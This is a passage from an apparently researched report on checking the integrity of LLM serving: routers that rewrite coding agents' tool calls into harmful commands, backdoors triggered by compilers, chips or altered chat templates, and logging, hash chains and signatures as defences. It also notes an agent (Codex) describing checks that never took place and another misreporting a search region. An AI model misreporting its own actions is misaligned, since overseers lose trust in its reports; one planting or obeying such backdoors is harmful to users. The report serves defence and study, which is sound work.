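Groq's tool calls were all well formed, but its model often called a tool when the official one did not, or failed to call one when the official one did. Together's model matched the official one more closely on when to call a tool, but some of its calls were malformed. Either fault can break an agent, and a test that checked for only one of them would have missed the problem at one of these hosts.

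A host can score low without cheating. Moonshot AI blames some failures on outdated software and on the labels that identify earlier tool calls in the history. Its own service rewrites those labels into K2's expected format before passing them to the model. A host that runs the right weights but skips this step can get worse tool calls. For example, the engineer whose vLLM server parsed only 218 of K2's tool calls was trying to match Moonshot's own service, which vLLM reports produced 1,286 calls on the same test with no formatting errors.

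Moonshot has an interest in the results because it sells access to the same models as the hosts it grades. But it published the test program and half of the requests, so a host that disputes its score can rerun much of the test. Hosts can also tune their systems to do well on the published half.

Moonshot released a broader set of checks with its Kimi K2.6 model in 2026. According to Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, many of the odd benchmark scores users had reported came from wrong sampling settings, and its own service now enforces the correct settings in thinking mode. The new checks include long mathematics problems, which reveal cache faults and damage from quantization that short tests miss. Running all the checks took about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics chips each, more than most customers would devote to checking a supplier.

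Even a perfectly accurate test would often find differences between honest hosts. Zhang, Zhang and Qin used IRIS to compare providers of the same open model on OpenRouter and could tell 14 of 15 pairs apart. They attribute this to differences in quantization and in the low-level programs that carry out the model's arithmetic. A customer can't tell whether such a difference breaks a promise without knowing what the provider promised and which settings it used.

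OpenRouter's *Router Metadata* describes an experimental option that adds details of the router's handling to each response. By default, responses do not show whether the router compressed the prompt or fell back to another provider. The added details can explain an unexpected result, but a dishonest operator could falsify them.

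## Experiments that change one layer on purpose

Unlike an outside auditor, an experimenter who controls a layer knows exactly what went into it and can change one thing while keeping everything else the same. In 2025 and 2026, researchers ran such experiments with routers, model compilers, chips and chat templates.

### A router that rewrites replies

The study of 428 routers found nine that altered tool calls, but its test agent ran every command it received. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* examined whether four widely used coding agents (Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode) would stop an altered command. The researchers assumed that the provider was honest and that only the router changed the provider's replies.

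A reply to a coding agent has two parts. The explanation is text for the developer to read, and the action is a tool call for the agent program to run. A router can change the action and leave an explanation that still sounds reasonable. The researchers tried four degrees of alteration:

| Degree | Explanation | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution | Removed | Replaced |
| Addition | Unchanged | Original kept, harmful one added |
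| Rewriting | Edited to match the new action | Harmful one inserted |
| Regeneration | New text from a model, blended with the task | Harmful one inserted |

The researchers wrote 400 harmful tool calls by hand, 100 each for running malicious code, introducing bugs, stealing private data and tampering with software packages. Of these, 277 ran shell commands, 74 created files and 49 edited existing files. The agents worked on three tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real software problems reported on GitHub.

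The researchers recorded one ordinary run of each task, then replayed the provider's replies, altering one at a random turn. This kept random variation in the model's replies out of the comparison, so any difference from the recording came from the altered reply. With 400 tool calls and three tasks, each configuration took 1,200 runs.

No agent stopped any of the altered actions. This is unsurprising for agents that run every command without asking, but the stricter modes failed too. In Claude Code's plan mode, the model is instructed in the prompt to only read files, but the harmful call came from the router, so the instruction had no effect on it. Some modes have a model review risky calls, but the review requests went through the same router. The study does not explain why Claude Code's acceptEdits mode also failed, even though that mode is meant to approve file edits and most of the harmful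 calls were shell commands.

The researchers left out Claude Code's default mode, which asks the user for approval, because they wanted to test the software without human decisions. The experiment therefore cannot show whether a person who read each command would have caught the harmful ones.

A developer who looked only at the finished work would have noticed little. The researchers ran Claude Code with four models and used substitution, the crudest alteration. The share of tasks completed fell by 0.9 percentage points with two of the models and 7.3 points with the other two. In one run, the agent was reading files to fix a false alarm in SQLFluff, a tool that checks database code. At the fourth turn, the altered reply made it download and run an unrelated script from the internet.

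### Allow-lists and review by a second model

The researchers then tried two defences with Claude Code, one at a time. One was an allow-list of websites and software packages, much like the policy gate in the study of 428 routers. The other used a second model to review each call, given a short description of the task and the most recent calls. The table shows the share of harmful calls that each defence stopped.

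| Defence | Substitution | Addition | Rewriting | Regeneration | Legitimate calls among those blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow-list | 34.9% | 44.1% | 31.1% | 30.8% | 30–44% |
| Review by DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 64.4% | 48.3% | 41.8% | 39.8% | 21–26% |
| Review by DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.1% | 42.4% | 41.5% | 39.1% | 9–14% |
| Review by Kimi-2.7 Code | 49.9% | 40.3% | 42.8% | 44.4% | 41–53% |
| Review by Qwen3.6-Plus | 64.0% | 51.1% | 51.8% | 50.8% | 15–20% |

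The last column gives the share of blocked calls that were legitimate, not the share of legitimate calls that the defence blocked. The allow-list blocked between 224 and 292 legitimate calls in each set of 1,200 runs, about one every four or five runs. DeepSeek-V4-Flash blocked about one every 15 runs, and Kimi blocked one every two or three. Against the two subtlest alterations, Kimi blocked more legitimate calls than harmful ones.

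An allow-list can't detect harm that involves no website or package, such as a bug in a new file. This helps explain why the allow-list did so much worse here than the policy gate in its first test.

All four reviewers did best when the router had removed the explanation. Calls that edited an existing file never reached them. These included 49 of the 400 harmful calls, so even a perfect reviewer could have stopped at most 88%. The researchers connected the reviewers directly to the model providers, an advantage that the agents' built-in review lacked. A developer who can reach models only through the router could not copy this arrangement.

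These percentages depend on the researchers' choice of harmful calls. A real attacker might use mostly shell commands, or mostly subtle bugs, and the defences would then score differently. The experiment also covers only three tasks, with one run for each pairing of task and harmful call. But the finding that no agent stopped an altered action depends less on the sample, because the agents had no independent way to check what the provider had sent. The researchers conclude that providers need to supply a way to do this.

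### Models that change when compiled

In the next experiment, Chen and colleagues used official, unmodified compilers and altered the models instead. They first checked how much compilation changes an ordinary model. They compiled three image classifiers with each of three compilers (PyTorch's own, TVM and ONNX Runtime), for both an ordinary processor and a graphics chip, and compared each compiled model with the original on 100 randomly chosen images. The numerical outputs always differed, by a millionth at most, but the predicted category never changed.

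A clean result on 100 images leaves room for a fair number of errors. If compilation changed the decision on a share p of images, the chance of seeing no change in a random sample of 100 would be

(1 − p)^100

For p = 3%, this is about 0.05, so the test gives good evidence that decisions change on fewer than about 3% of similar images. It gives no limit on how often decisions change for images chosen because they cause trouble.

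Chen and colleagues then built models with a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called a trigger. The backdoor worked only after compilation. They tested six image classifiers with the same three compilers and two kinds of processor, for a total of 36 combinations.

Before compilation, one of the classifiers, which sorts images into ten categories, correctly classified 87.8% of ordinary images and 86.7% of images with the trigger. It put 10.7% of the triggered images in the attacker's chosen category, about the rate expected by chance. After PyTorch's compiler compiled it, its accuracy on ordinary images was the same, but it put every triggered image in the attacker's category.

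The paper's abstract gives a success rate of 100%, but the detailed results are slightly lower, with at least 99.8% in 32 of the 36 combinations and about 97% in the other four. The method also reached 99% on BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models that the researchers used to classify program code and customer reviews.

A developer would have had trouble finding these backdoors by testing. On ordinary images, the original and compiled versions agreed at least 99.9% of the time, much like clean models. Four backdoor detectors gave the uncompiled models about the same scores as clean ones. Chen and colleagues could also aim a backdoor at one setting. In one such model, the trigger worked 99.8% of the time with PyTorch's compiler on a graphics chip and no better than chance in the other five settings. A company that compiled this model for an ordinary processor, tested it there and then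 deployed it on graphics chips would have missed the backdoor even if it had known the trigger.

### Near-ties

Rounding differences can alter a decision in a near-tie, as with the two almost equally probable tokens in an earlier example. Call a model's two highest outputs y₁ and y₂, and suppose that compilation changes each of them by no more than d. Their order can reverse only if

y₁ − y₂ ≤ 2d

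Suppose d is one millionth and, on ordinary images, the gap between the top two outputs is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10. The chance that a random image has a small enough gap is then 0.000002 ÷ 10, or one in five million. A random sample will almost never contain such an image. But someone with a copy of the model can adjust an image in small steps until the top two outputs are nearly equal.

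Chen and colleagues used this method on 100 of the most popular models on Hugging Face, without modifying them. For 31 of the models, they found images whose predicted category changed when PyTorch's compiler processed the model. They found no such images for the other 69, though some may exist.

The 31 models are weaker evidence of danger than the deliberately built ones. The researchers had to construct the images, and when a model is almost undecided about an image, its answer may be doubtful either way. They could replace many of the pixels with random values and still see the category change in at least 80% of trials, but they acknowledge that the remaining patterns are relatively large. In the models with deliberate backdoors, training had made the rest of the network sensitive to the compiler's rounding differences, so a small trigger could control the result on any image.

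Further training, tried as a defence, reduced the success rate from 100% to 24% and 18% in two ten-category models, where chance is about 10%, and to 4.8% in a model with 100 categories, where chance is about 1%. It did not remove near-ties, and between 88 and 126 of 1,000 inputs still yielded patterns that reliably changed the prediction.

Chen and colleagues also considered proving that a compiler preserves a model's decisions. Existing proof tools cover a limited number of compiler steps and check for logic errors. Rounding differences are usually not logic errors, so a compiler could pass such a check and still activate the backdoor. The researchers leave proofs that account for rounding to future work.

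### Backdoors that depend on the chip

Changing the hardware can have the same effect as compiling a model. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (Möller, Imgrund and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example in which two Nvidia chips each add up the squares of all the entries in a 100-by-100 table filled with 0.01. The exact answer is 1, but an A100 returned about 0.99999994 and an H100 about 0.99999905.

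They used such differences to make a model put a chosen image in different categories on two different chips. They tested three image classifiers on every pairing of five Nvidia devices. The method succeeded more than 94% of the time in every case except one, and the altered models typically kept 99.8% of their original performance. The exception was one classifier on a pair of devices with the same chip, one of them running under a virtualization layer. Both devices computed exactly the same numbers for that classifier, so there was no difference to exploit.

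This backdoor works on very few inputs. Its success rate fell as the researchers added more chosen images to the same model, and the method became ineffective with more than four. The attacker must also know in advance which images to target.

Loose, Mächtle and colleagues (2026) removed this restriction in *FloatDoor* and moved from classifiers to models that write text. They altered the open models Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B to behave differently depending on the hardware and software running them, whatever the prompt. In one test, the altered model was about three times as likely to write code with a security flaw on the target platform as elsewhere, given identical prompts. Its scores on two general benchmarks were similar on every platform.

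This matters for safety audits because an auditor usually runs a model on their own machines, and a customer later runs the same file on others. A byte-for-byte comparison would show that the files match, but the model could still behave differently, so the auditor would have to repeat the tests on the customer's platform. Loose and colleagues processed one prompt at a time, which kept the numerical effect of batching, described earlier, out of the comparison between platforms.

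### Chat templates with hidden instructions

The backdoors in compiled models took skill to build, but a chat template is much easier to alter because it is a short program in readable text. Many people download open models as GGUF files, which contain the model's weights and its template. Volunteers produce many of these files by converting the developer's model to a smaller format, and anyone who converts a model can also change its template.

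In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) altered templates to add a hidden instruction when the user's message contained a certain phrase. The instruction was to give plausible but wrong answers. The phrase was an ordinary request for a precise answer, which users might type without prompting from the attacker.

The experiment tested 18 models from seven families on 500 factual questions, using the original or the altered template, with or without the phrase. Accuracy averaged about 90% with the original template and no phrase. Adding only the phrase or altering only the template changed this by less than two percentage points on average. With both changes, accuracy fell to 15%.

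The wrong answers were fluent. Llama-3.1-8B named Sydney as the capital of Australia and Aldous Huxley as the author of *1984*. The effect varied widely between models. Accuracy fell to 0.2% for Llama-3.1-70B but only to 67.6% for Qwen3-4B. Fogel and colleagues found that models which follow instructions more closely tended to be easier to mislead in this way, but did not claim that one causes the other.

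A developer who inspects the final prompt, as hamel.dev recommends, will see the hidden instruction only if the test message contains the trigger phrase. Otherwise, the altered template produces the same prompt as the original. If one real message in 1,000 contains the phrase, a test with 100 real messages would miss the backdoor about 90% of the time (0.999^100 ≈ 0.90). A test would need about 3,000 messages to have a 95% chance of including the phrase, and the developer would still have to notice the false answer.

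Altered templates also affected agents. On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle tasks such as banking and travel, the hidden instruction made Mistral-8B carry out the attacker's goal in 61% of cases, GPT-OSS-20B in 69% and Qwen3-8B in 19%. Without the phrase, all three did so in less than 1% of cases. Qwen3-8B usually failed to carry out the attacker's goal because it concentrated on the user's task or ran out of tokens while reasoning. It did not refuse more often than the other two models.

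The benchmarks' defences against malicious instructions did little to stop the attack, because they check emails, web pages and tool descriptions. The template puts its text in the system message, where legitimate instructions normally appear. On a second benchmark, one defence reduced the attack's success rate with Mistral-8B from 83% to 36%, but the model then completed none of its legitimate tasks.

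An independent experiment had less uniform results. In *BadTemplate*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) had models classify texts and hid an instruction in the template to choose a certain category whenever a trigger word appeared. With Llama-3.1-70B, the instruction worked on 100% of phone text messages but only 36% of Amazon product reviews, where an unaltered model would choose that category about 17% of the time. With Mistral-Small, it had no effect on the product reviews.

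Wang and colleagues also report success rates of 91% to 100% for three hosted models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They could not change the providers' templates, so they put the hidden instruction in the system prompt. These results show how closely the models follow a system prompt, but they do not show that anyone outside a provider could alter its template.

### Finding altered templates

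Both groups found that Hugging Face's automatic security checks missed their altered templates. Those checks look for malware and unsafe file formats, and a template that adds a sentence to a prompt is neither. Fogel and colleagues reported the problem to Hugging Face in June 2025, and the company replied that it was not a vulnerability in its system. LM Studio, which makes a program for running models on a personal computer, replied that users are responsible for deciding which models to trust.

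Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to look for malicious instructions in 40 altered templates, five times each. It flagged them in only 15 of the 200 checks, and it never flagged 35 of the 40. It flagged none of the original templates. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer models may do better.

Comparing a template with the original developer's version is more reliable, because any added instruction shows up as a difference. Fogel and colleagues published a program that does this. It works even if the developer can't guess the phrase, which testing with ordinary messages can't do. Its weakness is false alarms, because many organisations change templates for good reasons, such as adding their own system prompt or safety rules. Somebody has to read each difference to decide whether it is harmful.

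Reviewing the templates may take less work than it seems. In April 2026, Hugging Face had more than 1.8 million GGUF files, but they contained only 3,130 distinct templates. The platform could review each template once and then recognise every copy. Fogel and colleagues also propose scanning for templates that look for specific words in a user's message and then add instructions. They expect such a scanner would have flagged the altered files from their experiments, but warn that an attacker could disguise the code.

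### How often anyone does this

An experiment can show that an attack works, but not how many people use it. The 400 harmful tool calls came from the researchers, who describe their collection as "a measurement instrument rather than a prevalence estimate". Fogel and colleagues counted the templates on Hugging Face, but not how many contain hidden instructions. The near-ties that Chen and colleagues found in 31 popular models arose by accident and are not evidence that anyone planted a backdoor.

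The experimenters also had advantages that an attacker may lack. In most of the compiler tests, they knew which compiler the victim would use, though some backdoors also worked with other compilers. Loose and colleagues assumed that the attacker could change the model file before the victim downloaded it and could use the same kind of hardware as the victim. An attacker with a template only needs to persuade people to download a file, so of the methods that alter a model file, this one seems the most likely to appear in practice.

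Only the study of 428 routers has counted attacks in real use, and its sample does not represent all routers. Researchers could count attacks in templates in a similar way by reading the 3,130 distinct ones. They could not count backdoors that depend on a compiler or chip this way, because those are hidden in a model's weights. The four detectors Chen and colleagues tried could not tell such weights from clean ones.

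## Recording what was actually executed

The researchers who sent altered tool calls to four coding agents knew what had changed because they had kept the provider's original replies. A developer usually has only the agent program's history. If a router rewrites a command on its way back, the history records the rewritten command as if the model had written it. To find which layer changed it, the developer needs copies of the command from before and after each layer.

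### What a record should contain

A useful record of each request includes the messages, tool definitions and settings that the agent program sent, the settings that applied after every layer filled in its defaults, and the final prompt as both text and tokens. A copy of the chat template is a poor substitute for the final prompt. The altered templates described earlier added their hidden instruction only when a message contained a certain phrase, so a developer would find the instruction by reading the final prompts from conversations containing that phrase.

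The record should also hold both the model name that the developer requested and the one that the server returned, since a mismatch between them revealed OpenAI's rerouting in Codex. It should hold three versions of each tool call: what the model produced, what the agent program received and what the machine ran. It should list the software version of every layer, because an update to a template or parser can change the result even if the developer's messages stay the same.

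In this invented example, a developer sets the temperature to 0 and asks an agent to run a project's tests. The table shows the request's path from top to bottom and the reply's path from bottom to top.

| Recorded at | Temperature in the request | Command in the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Agent program | 0 | pytest tests/login |
| Provider's entrance | Not set | pytest tests |
| Model server | 0.6 | pytest tests |

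The router, which sits between the agent program and the provider's entrance, removed the temperature setting and changed the command so that only the login tests ran. The model server then filled in its own default temperature of 0.6. Without the middle row, the developer would see that 0 had become 0.6 but could not tell whether the router or the provider was responsible. The comparison shows where the change happened but not why. The router's operator may have configured it to drop settings that a provider does not support.

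Developers who run every layer themselves can collect all three rows, but those who use a hosted model control only the first. The append-only log in the study of 428 routers therefore could not show what the model had written, although according to Crosley it also kept the router's address and details of the encrypted connection.

Full prompts take up a lot of space because each one repeats the whole history. If each turn adds 1,000 tokens, the prompts in a 50-turn session contain

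1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 1,275,000 tokens

although only 50,000 of them are new. A recorder can save the new tokens and a hash of the complete prompt. If some layer later drops part of the history, the saved pieces will no longer add up to a prompt with the right hash. Such a check on the final prompt would have detected Claude Code's deletion of old reasoning in March 2026 on the first affected turn.

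### Where to put the recorder

A model's description of its own actions can be false, as when Codex gave a user a detailed account of checks that never took place. Vispute and Kadam (2026), in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, propose checking such accounts against records that the agent cannot edit.

One agent that investigates faults in computer systems records at each step why it is acting, which tools it called, what it concluded and how this affects its plan. In one example, it finds that one of three database machines is refusing connections, drops its original plan, investigates that machine and discovers that it has run out of memory.

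Recorders at three places log what the agent actually does:

- At the tool connection, a wrapper around each tool server logs every request and response. The servers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools.
- In the shell, a hook logs each command and its arguments just before the command runs.
- In the file system, a background program logs every file that the agent creates, changes or deletes in its working folders.

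After the session, a script compares these logs with the agent's account. In one example from Vispute and Kadam's deployment, the agent reported searching the Montreal region but had sent a request for Ashburn.

The script gives each investigation a fidelity score between 0 and 1. Vispute and Kadam list five components of the score but no formulas. Two of the components have natural definitions:

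fabrication rate = reported calls missing from the logs ÷ all reported calls

hidden-call rate = logged calls missing from the report ÷ all logged calls

Suppose an agent reports 20 calls, the recorders log 24, and 18 appear in both. Two of the 20 reported calls were never logged, so the fabrication rate is 10%. Six of the 24 logged calls were never reported, so the hidden-call rate is 25%. The score's other three components are coverage of tool-server calls, coverage of shell commands, and how often the agent named the right tool. None of the five measures whether the agent reported a call's inputs correctly, so the Montreal error might not lower the score. The script does compare inputs, and Vispute and Kadam plan to count such mismatches separately. They have not published any scores yet, so it is not publicly known how often their agent's account is wrong.

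The recorders also cannot show why the agent acted. It might test a database connection because it is working through a list or because it recognised an error code, and the logs would be the same in both cases. If the agent said it would rule out a network fault, the script can at least check whether the agent then ran a network test.

All three recorders are on the developer's side of the router. If the router alters a command before it arrives, the agent program's history and the shell log will both contain the altered version, and the script will find no mismatch.

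*VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also records calls from outside the agent, and checks the whole sequence against a set of rules. In one driving-software task, an agent estimated the camera's motion and used the estimate to pick out moving objects without first validating the estimate, which was a required step. Each call looked acceptable by itself, so the omission was visible only in the full sequence. On 152 labelled runs, VIGIL found 95.8% of the violations, and 89.6% of its alarms were correct.

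VIGIL works only if its recorder captures every relevant action. Li and colleagues acknowledge that it does not capture what happens inside an opaque script. If an agent runs a script that contacts ten websites, the log may contain only one tool call. A recorder on the network connection would log all ten contacts, but encryption could hide what the script sent.

A log of executed commands also leaves out the ones that a safeguard stopped. Kahani, Barati and Addae (2026), in *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents*, therefore keep two records. One contains the actions that their monitor allowed, and the other adds everything it edited or blocked, along with the monitor's decision. An investigator needs the second record to find out what the agent tried to do.

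### Hash chains

Anyone who controls a machine can usually edit its logs. A *hash chain* makes such edits detectable by including the previous entry's hash in the calculation of the next one:

hash of entry i = H(hash of entry i − 1, contents of entry i)

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a simple version in which the first entry uses a fixed starting value. A checking program repeats the calculation from the beginning and reports the first entry that does not match.

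A toy hash function shows why this works. Suppose an agent issues refunds, and each entry's code is the last two digits of 7 times the previous code plus the amount. The starting code is 1.

| Entry | Refund | Previous code | Calculation | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $12 | 1 | 7 × 1 + 12 = 19 | 19 |
| 2 | $90 | 19 | 7 × 19 + 90 = 223 | 23 |
| 3 | $5 | 23 | 7 × 23 + 5 = 166 | 66 |

Someone now changes the second refund to $40 to hide a $50 overpayment. The calculation for entry 2 gives 7 × 19 + 40 = 173, so its code should be 73, but the logged code is 23. If the editor changes the code to 73, entry 3 no longer matches, because it still lists 23 as the previous code. Updating that number changes entry 3's own code from 66 to 16, so the editor has to recalculate every later entry as well.

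With two-digit codes, many different refunds would share a code. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which is designed to make it infeasible to find two entries with the same hash.

According to *VCT* (2026), Schneier and Kelsey combined hash chains with secret keys that change over time, so that an attacker who takes over a machine cannot alter the machine's earlier log entries undetected. *VCT* adapts the method to conversations, which can branch when a user returns to an earlier message and continues from there. Each round stores the hash of the round it follows, so every branch forms its own chain.

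A hash chain protects false entries as well as true ones. If an agent program records that all tests passed when it never ran them, the chain only makes that entry harder to correct later. The recorder's place in the system therefore matters more than the strength of the hash function.

### Copies outside the operator's control

In the refund example, an editor who recalculates entries 2 and 3 produces a log with no errors. Only someone who had noted the original final code, 66, would notice that it is now 16. *aiAuthZ* (2026) points out that when a privileged user rewrites the whole chain, only a comparison with an outside copy can reveal it. It therefore lets operators fetch the latest hash and store it where nobody can overwrite it.

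Investigators often have reason to doubt the operator. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) makes this point about logs that a company keeps within its own systems, and proposes publishing hashes of selected evidence on a blockchain while keeping the messages, approvals and tool-call inputs private.

How often an operator should publish a hash depends on how much recent history it can leave open to tampering. If it publishes one every hour, someone could rewrite up to an hour of recent entries without contradicting a published hash. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a security system for robots controlled by language models, suggests publishing a hash after every privileged action in high-risk settings and once per mission in a low-risk simulator.

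A *public append-only log* is another place to publish. Web browsers already use such logs to check website certificates. The log's operator hashes entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one hash, called the root, covers every entry. To show that an entry belongs to the log, the operator supplies the neighbouring hash at each level. A log of 2^20 entries (about a million) has 20 levels, so the proof needs only 20 hashes. A similar proof shows that a new version of the log only added entries to an old one.

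Readers still have to compare roots with one another, since a dishonest operator could show different people different versions of the log. Publishing also does not make the original entry true. If a router altered a command before it was logged, the public log will preserve a hash of the altered command.

### Responses signed by the provider

A digital signature from the provider would let a customer detect if a router changed the response on its way back. The provider signs the response with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the content has not changed. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) designed such a scheme in *Rewriting the Response Path* after measuring the damage a router could do without one.

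In one of their tests, Claude Code was repairing Django, a toolkit for building websites. The router changed one line of the model's edit, removing a protection against malicious text on a web page. The tests still passed, and the agent reported a verified fix. They also tested five models on APPS, a collection of programming problems. The altered solutions passed the public tests 62.4% of the time, compared with 65.4% for unaltered ones, and 99.7% of the altered solutions that passed contained the insecure change.

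In experiments by Luo and colleagues, the router had the model reword the text around each altered command so that the whole reply would sound natural. The two-sample test that outside auditors use still flagged 54.2% of these runs, so the results don't fully support the paper's claim that nobody can catch this kind of tampering afterwards. But an audit that takes many replies would come too late to stop the first bad edit.

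Signing the reply's exact bytes would cause false alarms, because honest routers often reformat messages. These two tool calls mean the same thing but have different bytes:

{"name": "shell", "arguments": {"command": "pytest tests"}}

{"arguments":{"command":"pytest tests"},"name":"shell"}

The scheme, called sign-c, first converts a reply to a standard form that contains only the tool calls, in order, and the reason the model stopped. It then signs

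b = (s, t, H(κ(q)), H(κ(c)))

Here, s identifies the session, t is the turn number, q is the request, c is the part of the reply that the agent will act on, κ converts each to its standard form, and H is a hash function. Including the request and the turn number prevents a router from reusing an old reply that carries a genuine signature.

A small program on the developer's machine checks the signature before the agent acts. The router could remove the signature, so the developer has to set up the program in advance to treat an unsigned reply from that provider as a failure. The developer also has to get the provider's public key from a source the router does not control, or the router could supply its own key.

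In the experiments, sign-c rejected every altered reply and accepted all 694 honest ones in the main test, though the true rate of false rejections could still be about 0.4%. The honest replies had reordered fields and changed spacing, but Luo and colleagues did not test replies that arrive piece by piece or routers that translate between providers' formats. Both are common in practice, and false rejections may be more frequent with them. Signing, checking and encryption added about 3 milliseconds to a typical wait of 17.8 seconds.

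The signature does not cover the model's explanation. A router could therefore leave a dangerous command unchanged and replace the model's warning about it with a reassuring sentence, which might persuade a person to approve the command.

*AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes signing the whole response together with a hash of the request. The developer chooses which parts of the request the hash covers and can include the absence of a setting. Then, if they leave the temperature blank and a router fills it in, the hashes before and after the change will differ. *AEX* also has a separate hash for the request after defaults are filled in, and every trusted layer that rewrites something can add a signed receipt linking the version it received to the version it passed on. When a response arrives in pieces, a hash chain reveals whether any are missing, reordered or altered.

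*AEX* comes closer than sign-c to recording a silent alteration where it happens. Its receipts contain hashes, so a developer needs the underlying text to see what a layer changed. *AEX* also does not prove which model weights a provider used or that the provider added no hidden prompt, so Anthropic could have put a valid signature on an answer that Fable 5's hidden safeguard had weakened. Guan has built a prototype and tested it on a simulated service.

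No major provider appears to sign its tool calls as of December 2026, and Liu and colleagues found none that did in April. The security company Airia reports in *Your AI Gateway Is a Skeleton Key* (2026) that Anthropic does sign blocks of the model's reasoning, but not its text or the tool calls that an agent program carries out.

The most recent evidence is Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2 November 2026), which states that a user cannot currently check whether a reply came from the claimed model or whether an attacker tampered with the tokens. Anthropic is developing a way to prove this, but Mint's *What is FlashProve?* reports that the company has announced no plan to use it in its products.

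Customers cannot add provider signatures themselves, so *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) proposes running the router in protected hardware that a customer can check without the provider's help. Signatures also don't stop a router from copying passwords and keys from a request, because it reads them before the provider signs anything.

### Binding an approval to its content

Many agent programs prompt a person to approve risky commands. Approval helps only if the program then runs what the person approved. A program that stores an approval under the tool's name will treat whatever that name later refers to as approved.

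The coding editor Cursor had this weakness until July 2025. The security company Check Point found that after a user approved a tool server in a shared project, someone else with access to the project could replace the command that started it, and Cursor would run the new command without asking again. Cursor's developers fixed the flaw, CVE-2025-54136, in version 1.3. Check Point showed that the attack worked, but not that anyone had used it against real users.

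A safer program stores a hash of everything the person approved, including the tool's description, the command, its arguments and the folder where it will run. Just before running the command, the program recalculates the hash and asks for approval again if anything has changed.

The program has to check more than the text of the command. For example, `npm test` runs whatever script the project's settings file lists under that name. If someone edits the script after the approval, the command and its hash stay the same. The program would need to include the script and any files it loads in the hash, or run the command on a saved copy of the project.

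The approval should come from a button or another mechanism that the model cannot operate. Kahani and colleagues test a case where a user types that they agreed to marketing emails the day before. Their monitor treats this as ordinary text and records consent only when the application's consent form reports it. The same rule would stop a model from approving its own command by writing that the user had agreed.

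*AuthGuard-R* records each decision in the hash chain together with the robot's action, so nobody can later attach the approval to a different action without breaking the chain. A draft published through the IETF, which develops internet standards, goes further by proposing that a model's tool call have no effect until a local program has checked it and bound it to a specific action. Neither Codex nor Claude Code works this way by default.

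If a router has already altered the command, the person sees and approves the altered version, and the program correctly runs it. To prevent this, the provider must sign the command, and the person's approval must cover the same signed content.

### What standard traces leave out

OpenTelemetry, an open project that sets common formats for monitoring software, has conventions for recording calls to models. Each call becomes a *span*, an entry that describes one operation and how long it took. According to its *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events*, a trace should include the name of the model that answered and the number of tokens used. Input messages are recorded only if the developer turns that option on.

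A trace with the recommended fields could therefore have revealed the switch from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2, but not a hidden instruction or an altered tool call. The token count might help detect a layer that removed half the prompt, but not a router that replaced one command with another of similar length.

Turning on message recording gives only a partial record of what the model received. The input field holds the chat history as a list of messages, not the tokens that a template and tokenizer produce from it. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines the span for a model call as the client's call to the service, so the span describes the request as the developer sent it, without any text that the server adds later.

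The conventions are also still changing. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* has "Development" status and tells existing tools to keep their current version by default, so two programs in the same chain may record the same event differently. In August 2026 TrueFoundry, which sells software for running AI systems, reported that support for recording message contents still varied between programming languages. For tool calls, IETF's *XAIP Receipts* (2026) found no widely used record format that different systems could share.

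These traces are also easy to alter. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) notes that the main tracing platforms rely on the operator to cooperate and do not commit their logs to an outside party. Such logs are adequate for a team looking for its own bugs but are weak evidence in a dispute with a router or a provider.

There are good reasons to leave messages out of logs by default. Prompts can contain customers' names, medical details, source code and passwords, and a complete log stores all of it in another place that a thief could attack. Kahani and colleagues point out that even a tool call that looks up a customer by email address counts as processing personal data under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. People can also ask a company to delete their data, which seems to conflict with keeping a log that nobody may change.

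*aiAuthZ* resolves part of this conflict by encrypting the sensitive contents, storing them separately, and calculating the chain from their hashes. An operator can then erase the contents without breaking the chain and add an entry recording the deletion. Someone can still check what each decision was and when it was made, but can no longer read the original message.

The remaining hash can reveal private data if the original was short. There are only 100 million possible eight-digit phone numbers, so anyone can hash them all and see which one matches. Adding a long random value to the number before hashing it prevents this, as long as the operator deletes the random value along with the contents.

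## Rerunning, attesting and proving a computation

A provider's signature would show that a reply arrived unchanged, but not which model wrote it. To find that out, someone has to check the computation itself. They can run it again, rely on hardware that reports which program it loaded, or require a mathematical proof of the result. They can also check a compiler's output before anyone uses it.

### Why a rerun can give different tokens

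A developer who reruns a provider's model with the same prompt and settings often gets a different reply. Thinking Machines sent one question about the physicist Richard Feynman to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

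The replies differed because of the batch-size effect described earlier, which Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRun*, illustrate with a sum of four numbers. A graphics chip runs *kernels*, small programs that each carry out one operation. If the batch contains a single request, a kernel may split the sum between two of the chip's processors to keep both busy. With four requests, each processor can handle whole requests and add their numbers from left to right. Near 100 million, 32-bit numbers are 8 apart, so the two orders can give different totals:

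One request: (100,000,000 + 3) + (3 + 3) = 100,000,008

Four requests: ((100,000,000 + 3) + 3) + 3 = 100,000,000

In the first line, the computer adds two of the 3s to get 6 before adding the large number, and it rounds the 6 up to 8. In the second, it adds each 3 to the large number separately and rounds it away.

*LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) tested how soon such differences change a reply by running 350 requests one at a time and then again in changing batches. The two replies to a request typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first mismatch, most pairs had almost no matching stretch. A developer whose rerun diverges at token 300 therefore can't tell from the text alone whether the cause was rounding or a different model.

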